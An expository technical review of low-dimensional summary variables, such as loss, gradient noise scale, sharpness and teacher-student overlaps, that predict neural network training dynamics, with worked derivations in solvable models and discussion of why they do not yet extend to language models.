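# Identifying low-dimensional summary variables that predict neural network training behaviour

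## Summary variables: what they are, how they are measured and what they should predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A small image classifier has millions of them, and the largest language models have up to trillions. Training sets these weights. A computer runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Long runs repeat this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

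People who train neural networks watch a dozen or so curves rather than individual weights, and these often give them a fair idea early on of which runs are going well. Each curve plots a summary variable, which is a single number computed from many of the network's weights, gradients, activations (the intermediate values inside the network for a given input) or outputs. Statisticians call these numbers summary statistics, and physicists call them order parameters or macroscopic variables. The log of such measurements from a run in progress is its telemetry. Whether a short list of summary variables can replace the full set of weights depends on the network and on what one wants to forecast.

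### A training run as a dynamical system

In mathematics a dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. Training fits this description exactly. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest method, the state is the vector θ of all weights and the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t)

Here g(t) is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to all weights, estimated from batch t, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights towards zero) are hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses. A training trajectory is the sequence of states a network passes through in one run. With Adam, a popular method for large models, the state also includes running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so it is three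 times as long as the weight vector.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that deep learning researchers are in a position rare in science. They know the equations of motion, because they wrote them, and they can record every weight and gradient. The paper argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

A summary map φ replaces the state by a few numbers, s = φ(θ). If the next values of s follow from the present values and the hyperparameters alone, the variables form a closed set, and one can forget the weights and simply iterate the rule for s. There is a plain test for this: two networks that agree on s must still agree on s after the next step, however much they differ otherwise. (With random batches they need only agree on average.)

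The current loss alone is not enough to predict the loss after the next training step. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss L = ½(10a² + b²) has a loss of 5 both at a = 1, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = √10. The loss curves ten times more strongly along a than along b, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces it to 0 from the first point but only to 4.05 from the second. The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector, distinguishes the two points before the step is taken. It is 10 at the first and about 3.2 at the second.

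### Low dimension, sufficiency, and sufficient for what

In *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) require summary variables to be low-dimensional, meaning few in number compared with the neurons in the network, and sufficient to predict behaviour across learning. Ideally, a closed set of equations describes how the variables evolve, and the network's performance follows from them. The paper was written for neuroscientists, who can now record large populations of neurons while an animal learns and face much the same problem of deciding which features of the recording matter.

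Almost anything meets the first requirement, since any average over neurons is a single number. The second is much harder to meet, though theorists have derived variables that do so in some simple models. Even in those models, the obvious choice can be insufficient. For wide, deep networks, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that a full record of how similarly each layer responds to different inputs is in general not enough to predict performance over the course of learning. Prediction also requires the corresponding similarities between gradient signals, as well as information about the outputs, so a laboratory that logs only activations is missing part of the state.

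Whether summary variables are sufficient also depends on their purpose. Rotating a layer's activity doesn't change the similarity measures just mentioned, so every neuron can change its role while the summary variables and the performance they predict stay the same. The variables are therefore adequate for forecasting accuracy but not for identifying what each neuron does.

For training runs it helps to keep three targets apart, because a variable can serve one and fail another.

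The least ambitious goal is to predict the final result, usually the loss on held-out examples when training ends. One can do this without modelling how training unfolds, by regressing the final results of a few hundred finished runs on measurements from their first few epochs (passes through the training data). If the purpose is to stop bad runs early, it is enough to rank the runs correctly.

Predicting the whole curve is harder because errors compound. A rule for s that overshoots by 0.1% at every step is off by a factor of about 2.7 after a thousand steps.

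Summary variables should also predict events, such as a sudden spike in the loss or divergence, where the numbers grow until the computation breaks down. These predictions are hard to judge because events are rare and often have an obvious cause. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released measurements from more than 400 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators, including runs that failed. Nine of the 75 image-generation runs diverged, after roughly half the training time and particularly at the larger learning rates. Twelve language-model runs also diverged, all at the two largest learning rates tested. Always predicting "no divergence" would be right for about 88% of the image-generation runs but would miss every divergence. The experimenter also knows the learning rate before training starts, and it already carries much of the information about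 which runs will diverge. A summary variable is therefore useful only if it improves on predictions made from the learning rate alone.

### Who wants such variables, and who doubts them

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this problem in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. In the *Learning Theory* part of the agenda, AISI asks which coarse-grained coordinates describe training, and suggests spectral properties of weight matrices, alignment between gradients and data, and the effective dimensionality of representations as candidates. It also asks whether researchers can write dynamical equations for these coordinates that predict training outcomes, including whether a run will recover or diverge after a perturbation such as corrupted data, adversarial gradients or a change in hyperparameters. AISI lists this among questions on which it knows of no prior work.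 That seems right for large models, but physicists have had equations of this kind for small ones since the 1990s.

The purpose of predicting training behaviour is to control it. If developers could forecast that a particular learning-rate schedule will lead a model towards harmful behaviour, they could intervene during the run instead of relying on tests of the finished model.

Predicting how a network recovers from a perturbation is harder than predicting an undisturbed run. In undisturbed runs many quantities rise and fall together, so a variable can predict well just because it is correlated with the one that matters. A perturbation breaks these correlations. It might leave the network with a loss typical of step 10,000 but a gradient norm that is not, and a rule fitted to undisturbed runs has no data from such states. Only a set of variables that is close to closed should still predict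 well there, so perturbations are a good test of closure as well as a practical concern.

Simon and colleagues are the most confident advocates of the general programme. They argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging and that it will be a "learning mechanics", by analogy with statistical or continuum mechanics. It will study the dynamics of training, aim to predict coarse aggregate statistics rather than individual weights, and be judged by whether its average-case predictions match experiments. Their strongest evidence is regularities like neural scaling laws, in which the final loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size. They also warn that most macroscopic statistics obey no simple and general law, or at least seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

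A reviewer on an online forum for AI safety research accepted that some theory of this sort would probably exist but doubted that it would be of much use. The reviewer argued that the theory has mostly explained things practitioners had already found, and that its one notable practical contribution, a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate as networks get wider, could equally have come from trial and error or from a toy model. Engineers who work on large language models had told the reviewer that the academic theory did not help them. The reviewer also objected that a theory of aggregates is not meant to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

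Simon and colleagues anticipated a version of this complaint in their paper. They concede that the objects theorists understand are primitive next to a language model and that building up to one will take considerable time. In the near term, they place their hope in "local theories" of single components, which can be useful without a theory of the whole. They cite scaling laws, hyperparameter rules, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and some recent optimisers. Within days of the review, the reviewer conceded in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks were much more interesting than the review had allowed. That concession doesn't answer the practical complaint, because work can be interesting without being useful.

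How much this criticism matters depends on what is being predicted. Forecasting that a run will diverge requires no knowledge of the algorithm inside the network, so that part of the criticism doesn't apply. It applies fully to forecasting deceptive behaviour, which AISI would like to do, because nobody has yet shown that any of the usual aggregates contains information about such behaviour.

### How to measure the usual candidates

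The table gives the quantities that come up most often, with what each one costs and where its error comes from.

| Variable | What it is | Extra cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average error over examples | None on training batches; a forward pass on held-out ones | Differences between examples |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector | Almost none | Batch noise, which pushes it upward |
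| Gradient noise scale | Variance of the gradient between examples, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient | Almost none when several processors share a batch | Large; needs averaging over many steps |
| Weight norm | Length of the weight vector | One pass over the weights | None |
| Sharpness | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss | Tens of gradient computations | Choice of examples |
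| Activation saturation | Share of units on the flat part of their response | A forward pass on a fixed set of inputs | Small for averages over many units |
| Largest attention logit | Highest raw matching score between two tokens | Small, but fast attention code does not keep the scores | Grows with the number of tokens examined |
| Effective rank | Number of directions that a matrix substantially uses | A singular value decomposition | For activations, too few examples |
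| Local learning coefficient | How quickly the region of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens | Hundreds to thousands of gradient steps | Random sampling and the sampler's settings |

The loss is the easiest summary variable to measure, but it is noisier than people tend to assume. If losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 256 has a standard error of 0.06, and reducing that to 0.01 takes 10,000 examples. The gradient norm has a worse problem, which is easiest to see using the gradient noise scale.

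McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, wanted to know why a batch of over a million was useful for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 when image recognition models could apparently use only thousands or tens of thousands. Let G be the true gradient, H the Hessian, and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradient between examples. If one takes a step of size ε along the gradient from a batch of B examples, a second-order expansion gives

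expected new loss ≈ L − ε‖G‖² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The middle term is the gain from going downhill. The last is the penalty from curvature, which noise makes larger and a bigger batch makes smaller (tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). Choosing the best ε for each B yields an improvement of

ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when B is far below B_noise, but mostly wastes computation when B is far above it. At B = B_noise, a step achieves half of the possible improvement. Because working with H takes a lot of computation, McCandlish and colleagues assume that it is a multiple of the identity matrix, an assumption they call unrealistic. This gives the commonly used version, B_simple = tr(Σ)/‖G‖².

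Estimating the noise scale requires gradient norms at two batch sizes, because the squared norm from a batch of B examples is on average ‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B. Suppose batches of 100 give a squared norm of 11 and batches of 1,000 give 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 9 = tr(Σ) × (1/100 − 1/1,000), so tr(Σ) = 1,000, ‖G‖² = 1 and the noise scale, tr(Σ)/‖G‖², is 1,000. At a batch size of 100, the measured squared norm is 11 when the true value is 1, so someone who logs gradient norms at small batch sizes is mostly recording noise.

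The estimate is very sensitive to measurement error. If the large-batch reading were 1.6 instead of 2, the answer would be about 1,880. If it were below 1.1, the estimate of ‖G‖² would be negative and the ratio would be meaningless. Averages of the numerator and of the denominator each converge to the right value, but an average of their ratio does not, so one has to smooth them separately before dividing. Aach and colleagues do this with moving averages over the run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) bases its estimates for the 1B and 7B versions of the language model OLMo on batch sizes of 1 and 64, averaging over 4,096 batches of unseen data.

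A small batch of 1 is a good choice. According to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024), for the same number of examples processed, a smaller small batch always gives a lower standard error, and the size of the large batch makes no difference. However, norms for single examples need either extra passes or custom code. When several graphics processors share a batch, both norms are already available, because each processor computes its own gradient before they combine them. The small batch is then each processor's share, so the standard error is higher if that share contains more than one example.

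McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with the critical batch size, the point beyond which the speedup from larger batches no longer justifies the extra computation, and found that the two agreed to within an order of magnitude across eight tasks. Newer data from Aach and colleagues suggest that the noise scale tends to overestimate the critical batch size for classification and underestimate it for generative models. They also found that, for one language model on one dataset, the measured noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16. The noise scale therefore depends not only on the model and dataset but also on the part of parameter space the network reaches at a given learning rate.

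Two other patterns in the same data are more encouraging. Networks of different sizes have roughly the same noise scale at the same training loss, which illustrates how a statistic can follow a regular pattern once it is plotted against the right quantity. Runs with well-matched learning rates and batch sizes also follow similar noise-scale curves, while runs that end with a worse loss deviate substantially from them. The noise scale might therefore give early warning of bad tuning, but the evidence is only suggestive because Aach and colleagues identified the good runs by their final loss and trained each configuration with a single random seed.

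Software can estimate sharpness without writing out the Hessian H, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. The product of H with a vector v is the derivative of the gradient in the direction v, and computing it takes about as much computation as two gradients. Power iteration starts from a random v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The component along the most curved direction grows fastest until it dominates. For the two-weight model above, with curvatures of 10 and 1 and a start at equal parts of each, successive estimates are 5.5, 9.91 and 9.9991. Convergence takes longer in real networks because the leading eigenvalues lie closer together. The method also finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute size, which can be negative. On a small sample of examples, the estimate is too high on average because noise in the matrix tends to raise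 its largest eigenvalue. Researchers measure sharpness because it follows an unusually clear pattern under full-batch gradient descent, where it tends to climb and then settle near 2 divided by the learning rate.

The weight norm, by contrast, is trivial to compute and has no sampling noise, but it is hard to interpret because networks with different norms can compute the same function. Many networks use the ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, which is called a rescaling symmetry. For example, the squared weight norm of f(x) = a·ReLU(wx) is 2 when w = a = 1 and 100.01 when w = 10 and a = 0.1, but f gives the same output for every input in both cases. Layers that normalise their inputs create another such symmetry,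 since the scale of the weights just before them has no effect on the output.

The weight norm can affect how a network trains even when it doesn't affect the network's outputs. If both versions of f fit a single data point at x = 1 perfectly and the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness is a² + w², so it also jumps from 2 to 100.01. The larger the sharpness, the smaller the learning rate at which training becomes unstable. For weights in front of a normalising layer, doubling the norm halves the gradient. Simon and colleagues describe how symmetries of this kind produce quantities (w² − a² for f) that stay constant when the learning rate is vanishingly small and that SGD changes slowly and predictably.

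Some candidates describe the units inside the network. A unit saturates when its response has gone flat, so that small changes to its input barely change its output and hardly any gradient flows back through it. For units that level off at −1 and 1, one counts the outputs whose absolute value exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. For ReLU units, the usual count is of "dead" units, which output zero for every input in a fixed test set. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) logs the more detailed activation pattern, which lists which units are on and which are off for each input.

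Attention logits are the matching scores between tokens (words or pieces of words) in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model exponentiates these scores to decide how much each token takes from the others. A lead of 10 in the raw score means a weight about 22,000 times larger, so when the largest logit grows, attention concentrates on single tokens and its gradients shrink. Because the measurement is a maximum, it rises as more tokens are examined, so comparisons only make sense at a fixed sample size.

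Effective rank is a version of matrix rank that gives less weight to small singular values. One common definition divides each singular value by the sum of them all, computes the entropy of these fractions and takes its exponential. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. The effective rank of an activation matrix cannot exceed the number of examples, so small samples can make representations look lower-dimensional than they are.

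Of these variables, the local learning coefficient takes the most compute to measure. AISI mentions it alongside the training loss as a candidate for telling phases of training apart. Near a trained solution, the volume of weight space with loss within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as a power of ε as ε goes to zero, and the coefficient is that power. A quadratic minimum in d dimensions gives d/2. Flatter, degenerate minima give less. For example, a single weight with loss w⁴ gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. To estimate the coefficient, one runs noisy gradient descent from the solution with an added pull back toward it, averages how far the loss rises above its starting value, and multiplies by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. The estimate depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

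### Locality and additivity

Most methods for finding and using these variables lean on one or more of three assumptions.

Locality in time is the assumption that the present values of the chosen variables, without their history, determine what happens next. For example, the current temperatures of a cup of coffee and the room determine how hot the coffee will be in five minutes, regardless of how hot it was an hour ago. The position of a ball in flight is not enough to determine where it will go next, because that also depends on its velocity. The full state of a training run always has this property if it includes the optimiser's running averages. A summary of that state can lose the property, sometimes because of how it is measured. Aach and colleagues, for instance, compute some of their noise-scale curves with a moving average that keeps 99.5% of its old value at each update, so each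 point depends on roughly the last 200 measurements.

Locality in parameter space is the assumption that a linear or quadratic approximation around the current weights describes the next training steps. Such an approximation works for small changes in the weights but fails for large ones. The derivation of the noise scale relies on this assumption because it expands the loss to second order and considers one step at a time. A result by Pérez-Corral and colleagues seems to support the assumption for ReLU networks. They prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a sufficiently small change to the weights leaves a given input's activation pattern (which units are on or off) unchanged. In their experiments on fairly small networks, changes in activation patterns also died down about three times earlier than changes in the weights, which suggests that the patterns are mostly settled for long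 stretches of late training.

However, the theorem does not specify how small the change must be, and the change permitted for a whole dataset is the smallest permitted for any of its inputs. Even with every pattern frozen, the output is a product of the weight matrices of successive layers, so it is linear in the input but not in the weights, which training changes.

Additivity is the assumption that the joint effect of several factors is the sum of their separate effects. A supermarket bill is additive, because the price of bread does not depend on whether there is milk in the basket. Successive discounts are not additive. Taking 20% off and then 10% off reduces the price by 28%, not 30%. Their effects do add on the logarithm of the price, so some failures of additivity come only from a poor choice of scale. But no change of scale can make effects additive when one of them switches sign.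 Aach and colleagues report cases that match a known rule for Adam, that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. If so, the same increase in the learning rate can lower the final loss at a large batch size and raise it at a small one.

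## Simple models in which the right variables can be derived

In a few small models, one can prove that a short list of summary variables forms a closed set. The proofs show what makes a list of variables sufficient and what can prevent it from being sufficient. The models also provide known answers for testing methods that search for summary variables in data.

### Regression with equal curvatures

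Suppose a linear model has to learn a fixed rule y = w*·x from noiseless examples. The inputs x are isotropic Gaussian, meaning that their d components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each step of SGD uses B fresh examples and follows the gradient of half the squared error. If e = w − w* is the error in the weights, the expected loss on a new example is ½‖e‖², and one step changes e to

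e − (η/B) Σ x(x·e)

where the sum runs over the batch. Expanding the squared length of this vector gives ‖e‖², a cross term that averages −2η‖e‖², and η² times the squared length of the batch gradient.

The size of the batch gradient takes a little more work. The gradient from one example has an expected squared length of (d + 2)‖e‖². The component of x along e contributes 3, which is the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian, and the other d − 1 components contribute 1 each. For two different examples, the inner product of their gradients averages ‖e‖². A batch contains B examples paired with themselves and B(B − 1) pairs of different ones, so dividing the total by B² gives ‖e‖²(1 + (d + 1)/B). Therefore

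expected new ‖e‖² = ‖e‖² × [1 − 2η + η²(1 + (d + 1)/B)]

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, give this formula for any batch size and credit Werfel and colleagues with the case B = 1. The bracketed factor does not depend on the weights, so the loss alone is a closed set of variables. With d = 100, B = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is 0.9902, and a thousand steps reduce the expected loss nearly 19,000-fold. Raising the learning rate to 0.02 makes the factor 1.0008, and the expected loss slowly grows.

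The gradient noise scale in this model is exactly d + 1 throughout training. At the best learning rate, B/(B + d + 1), each step removes a fraction 1/(1 + (d + 1)/B) of the loss, as the formula of McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei predicts. Their simplifying assumption about the Hessian holds exactly here.

The formula describes an average over runs, and single runs can behave very differently. In an extreme case, with one weight, one example per batch and a learning rate of 1, the squared error in a typical run shrinks by more than half per step. Its average over runs doubles at every step, but only because the error grows enormously in rare runs. With many weights and suitably small steps, the random fluctuations largely cancel within each run, which is why most exact results concern the limit of large d.

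Noise in the training outputs leaves the rule closed but adds a constant to it, so the error levels off instead of falling to zero. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) gives a formula for this level. With d = 100, B = 1 and noise of variance 1, halving the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the level of ‖e‖² from about 1.02 to about 0.34, but ‖e‖² takes longer to reach it.

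### Two curvatures, two variables

As the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 1 showed, the loss is not sufficient when it curves more in some directions than in others. In linear regression this happens when the inputs have unequal variances. Take two weight errors, a and b, this time with curvatures of 1 and 0.01:

L = ½(a² + 0.01b²)

Under gradient flow, the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, a shrinks as e^(−t) and b as e^(−0.01t). The points (1, 0) and (0, 10) both have a loss of 0.5. After one unit of time, the loss has fallen to about 0.068 starting from the first point and 0.490 starting from the second.

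The gradient norm again tells the points apart. Its square, G = a² + 0.0001b², is 1 at the first and 0.01 at the second, and under gradient flow dL/dt = −G. However, knowing how fast the loss is falling now doesn't settle how fast it will fall later. For that one needs dG/dt, which depends on yet another quantity. If M_n is the sum over directions of (curvature)ⁿ × (error)², then L = ½M₁, G = M₂ and

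dM_n/dt = −2M_(n+1)

so each moment needs the next one. With only two curvatures, this hierarchy ends early. Both 1 and 0.01 satisfy h² = 1.01h − 0.01, so M₃ = 1.01M₂ − 0.01M₁, and

dL/dt = −G
dG/dt = 0.04L − 2.02G

The loss and gradient norm therefore form a closed set of variables. A method that looks for equations of motion in recorded data, such as sparse regression, should recover these two equations.

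Predicting the loss curve generally requires k variables when there are k distinct curvatures, because the curve is a sum of k exponentials whose sizes can vary independently. Directions with the same curvature share one variable, and directions in which the weights start without error need none.

Fewer variables can be enough late in training. In a run that starts from (1, 10), the component along the fast direction has almost vanished by t = 5, and G equals 0.02L to within about half a percent. Someone who studied only the later part of the run would conclude that the loss alone is a closed set of variables, but that would fail once a perturbation pushed the fast coordinate a away from zero.

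### Many curvatures, noise and real images

The same count holds for SGD with small batches, but noise couples the directions. For a batch size of 1, let h_i be the variance of input i and u_i the expected squared error of its weight. In the notation used here, Valeyre's exact rule is

new u_i = (1 − 2ηh_i + 2η²h_i²) u_i + η²h_i (Σ h_j u_j + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the output noise. The directions influence each other only through the sum, which is twice the expected loss without the output noise. Inputs with K distinct variances need K quantities, and the system collapses to one equation when all variances are equal.

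This rule also predicts when the expected error diverges. Full-batch gradient descent on this model is stable for learning rates below 2 divided by the largest curvature. With one example per step, Valeyre proves that the limit lies between 2/(S + 2h_max) and 2/S, where S is the sum of all curvatures and h_max is the largest. For 100 curvatures of 1, the limit falls from 2 with the full batch to about 0.02 with one example per step. For curvatures of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the one-example limit is about 0.61 whether there are 100 of them or many more, because the extra directions add almost nothing to S, although they do slow training.

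Sharpness (h_max here) is therefore not enough to predict divergence in noisy training. In this model, the ratio S/h_max provides most of the additional information needed. Valeyre calls this ratio the effective rank, although it differs from the entropy-based effective rank described earlier. The stability condition is an old result from signal processing, where engineers have long used the same model as an adaptive filter.

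Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, and very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models because their weights move so little. Their Gaussian theory predicted the test loss accurately in both cases, while the isotropic formula incorrectly predicted an exponential curve for MNIST instead of a power law.

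The power law comes from summing exponentials with widely different rates. If the k-th curvature falls as k^(−b) and the corresponding part of the initial loss falls as k^(−a), with a and b above 1, the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/b) when the gradient noise is small. For example, a = 2 and b = 1.5 give an exponent of −2/3, so a tenfold reduction in the loss takes about 32 times as many steps. An exact description would need thousands of variables, but two exponents are enough to describe the shape of the curve. This is encouraging for forecasting, although the exponents depend on the data and the target, and the derivation assumes that the features stay fixed during training.

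### Teacher and student networks

In two 1995 papers, David Saad and Sara Solla analysed networks that learn features. In their model, a fixed teacher network labels random Gaussian inputs, and a student network trains on these labels, seeing each example once. Both networks have one hidden layer with a few units, and the input dimension d is very large.

Student unit i receives the weighted sum h_i = w_i·x/√d, and teacher unit k receives w*_k·x/√d. The input affects the two outputs only through these few sums. Since x is Gaussian, the sums are jointly Gaussian too, and their covariances are the overlaps

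Q_ij = w_i·w_j/d and R_ik = w_i·w*_k/d

together with the teacher's overlaps with itself, T, which never change. The expected loss is an average over this small Gaussian distribution, so Q and R determine it completely.

To see why they also determine their own future, take a single linear unit in each network. If δ is the student's error on an example, one step changes w by −ηδx/√d. As a result, R changes by −η/d times the product of δ and the teacher's sum. Q changes by −2η/d times the product of δ and the student's sum, plus (η²/d)δ²(x·x/d), where x·x/d is close to 1. Each change is tiny, so over many steps only the averages matter. Measuring time τ as the number of steps divided by d gives

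dR/dτ = η(T − R)
dQ/dτ = −2η(Q − R) + η²(Q − 2R + T)

The equations depend on no other property of the weights. For the loss ε = ½(Q − 2R + T), the two equations combine into dε/dτ = −(2η − η²)ε, which matches the regression formula in the limit of large d. With nonlinear units, the equations are longer and the loss alone no longer determines its own rate of change, but the overlaps still determine theirs.

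Zavatone-Veth and colleagues count N + N² + NK summary variables for a student network with N units and a teacher network with K units when the student's output weights are also trained. With 10,000 inputs and two units in each network, 10 variables replace the student's 20,002 weights.

These models predict a plateau in the loss, which falls quickly at first, then hardly changes for a long time, and then falls again. Swapping two hidden units leaves the student's output unchanged, and a student with small random weights starts close to a symmetric state in which all its units are alike. Early in training, every unit therefore learns the same mixture of the teacher's units. Further progress requires the units to specialise, but the differences between them start out tiny and grow slowly. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* reports that such plateaus also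 occur in simulations that reuse a fixed training set.

The loss is nearly flat on the plateau, so it gives little indication of when the plateau will end. The overlaps can be used to forecast this because they follow a closed set of equations, but they must be measured precisely. If the difference between two units grows exponentially, reducing its initial size from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the time it takes to become large. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that, for students with more units than their teacher, the length of the plateau grows in proportion to the number of student units, while its height stays the same. Two runs can therefore have practically the same loss but leave the plateau at quite different times.

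### When summary variables close in the limit

The 1995 derivation applies to one family of networks. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) gives general conditions under which a chosen list of summary variables follows closed dynamics as the dimension goes to infinity. The result covers online SGD with a constant step size, where every step uses new data.

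The expected change of a summary variable in one step has two parts. One comes from moving down the average gradient and is proportional to the step size. The other comes from gradient noise acting on the variable's own curvature and is proportional to the square of the step size. Ben Arous and colleagues call a list of variables asymptotically closable if, after division by the step size, the sum of these parts and the covariance of the random changes both approach functions of the listed variables alone. Some technical bounds on gradients and derivatives must also hold. The trajectories of the variables then converge to the solution of a differential equation, which contains a noise term if the random changes do not average out.

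The form of the equation depends on the step size. Below a critical scale, typically 1/d, the noise part vanishes and the summary variables behave as they would under gradient flow on the expected loss. At the critical scale the noise part remains and can change where training ends up. The linear unit above is an example, since its step size is at the critical scale after allowing for the factors of √d. Its η² term is the remaining noise part. Under gradient flow, which lacks this term, the loss would decay at any η, but with the term it grows once η exceeds 2.

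Ben Arous and colleagues apply the theorem to several problems. Recovering a hidden direction from a noisy matrix or tensor takes 2 variables. A two-layer network that separates two Gaussian clusters takes 7. A network with four hidden units that learns XOR, a classification problem that no straight line can solve, takes 22. The 22 are 4 output weights, 8 alignments between hidden units and the two relevant data directions, and 10 inner products between the remaining parts of the hidden weights. In some of these problems, random initialisation leads to a poor solution with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows. A forecast made before training can then give at most a probability for each outcome.

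Researchers can use the theorem to confirm that a list of variables closes, but they must first propose the list, usually by noticing a symmetry or by computing derivatives until no new quantities appear.

### Momentum and attention

Jagannath et al. (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD: Momentum and Adaptive Step-Sizes*, relax some of the assumptions by extending the limit theorems to momentum and adaptive step sizes, both of which are used in practical optimisers. They find that adding momentum without changing the step size amplifies the effects of high dimension and can make results worse. They also find that normalising the gradient widens the range of step sizes that lead to good solutions.

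Some architectures have summary variables that obey an exact, closed set of equations even when the input dimension is finite. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that, whenever the objective depends only on the second moments of the hidden units' weights, the current values of those moments determine how they evolve under gradient flow. This result covers two-layer linear networks of any width, but the set of variables can be large. A network with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 6,105 second moments.

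Attention is closer to current practice. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a single layer in which several attention heads have to find the one informative token in a sequence. That token carries a signal built from a few hidden directions, and the other tokens are pure noise. The closed set consists of each head's alignment with each hidden direction and a small matrix describing the part of the heads' weights outside those directions. Two heads and two directions give 7 independent variables, compared with 20,000 weights in the simulations, which use dimension 10,000.

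The equations match those simulations very well. All heads first align with the average signal, which takes about one unit of training time in the simulated example. Their alignment with the second direction then stays near zero until about time 10, when the heads start to specialise. Sagitova and colleagues prove that this wait grows with the logarithm of the dimension when the average signal and the initial weights are small. The time at which specialisation starts varies between runs, and to match a particular simulation they had to start the equations from the alignments measured in that run. They also report similar behaviour when the hidden signals come from MNIST images, although the task is still artificial.

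*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger family of attention models, which can have several layers and heads and whose attention matrices grow in rank with the embedding dimension (the length of the vector representing each token). In the high-dimensional limit, finitely many averages of the attention matrices determine the expected loss. But under the usual ways of training these matrices, no finite list of such averages is closed in general, meaning that the current values of the averages are not enough to predict how they change.

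A transformer trains factors whose product is the attention matrix S, rather than adjusting S directly. In the simplest version S = WWᵀ, and the gradient with respect to W contains an extra factor of W. The rate of change of an average over products of two attention matrices therefore involves products of three, whose rate of change involves products of four, and so on. The quadratic model has the same kind of hierarchy, but here there isn't a small number of curvatures to end it. Xu and colleagues give a solvable example in which no finite system of differential equations can reproduce all possible trajectories. Adjusting S directly would give a finite closed set, so whether one exists can depend on how the network stores the matrix.

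One can truncate the hierarchy by setting all products beyond a chosen length to zero. Given enough weight decay, the resulting error shrinks exponentially with that length. In simulations with an embedding dimension of 400, truncating at a greater length matched SGD better. An approximately closed set may therefore be good enough for prediction.

In the version with two separate factors, S = UVᵀ, the factors resemble the separate query and key matrices of a real transformer. Here the average attention score changes much faster than the other variables. After a brief initial phase, it settles at a value determined by those variables, and can then be computed from them instead of tracked separately. The initial phase still matters because it can determine whether the network escapes an uninformative starting state within the time the analysis covers.

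### Why the derivations stop short of language models

Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle. The dynamics are nonlinear and coupled, and nobody has found a simple way to characterise the data. The solvable models avoid the data problem by assuming Gaussian inputs. This assumption may be less restrictive than it sounds, because many large-scale properties of high-dimensional systems do not depend on the details of the underlying distributions, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with this, but those networks had fixed features, and text has long-range structure that a Gaussian model with a fixed, short sequence cannot represent.

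Width may be the bigger obstacle. There are far fewer overlaps than weights when the student has a handful of hidden units and thousands of inputs, but in a language model the numbers of units and inputs are similar. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, learning from a teacher of the same size, has about 16.8 million weights, while the formula N + N² + NK gives 33.6 million summary variables, about twice as many. Further reduction is possible if the overlap matrices have a simple structure, but someone would have to show that they do.

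For very wide and deep networks, theorists replace overlaps between weights with the similarity matrices mentioned earlier, which have one entry for each pair of examples. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show a close match between such a theory and networks with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on 10 examples. Each layer's matrix then has 55 distinct entries, but it would have about 500 billion with a million examples. The full equations also include memory terms, so the current similarities alone are not sufficient to predict training.

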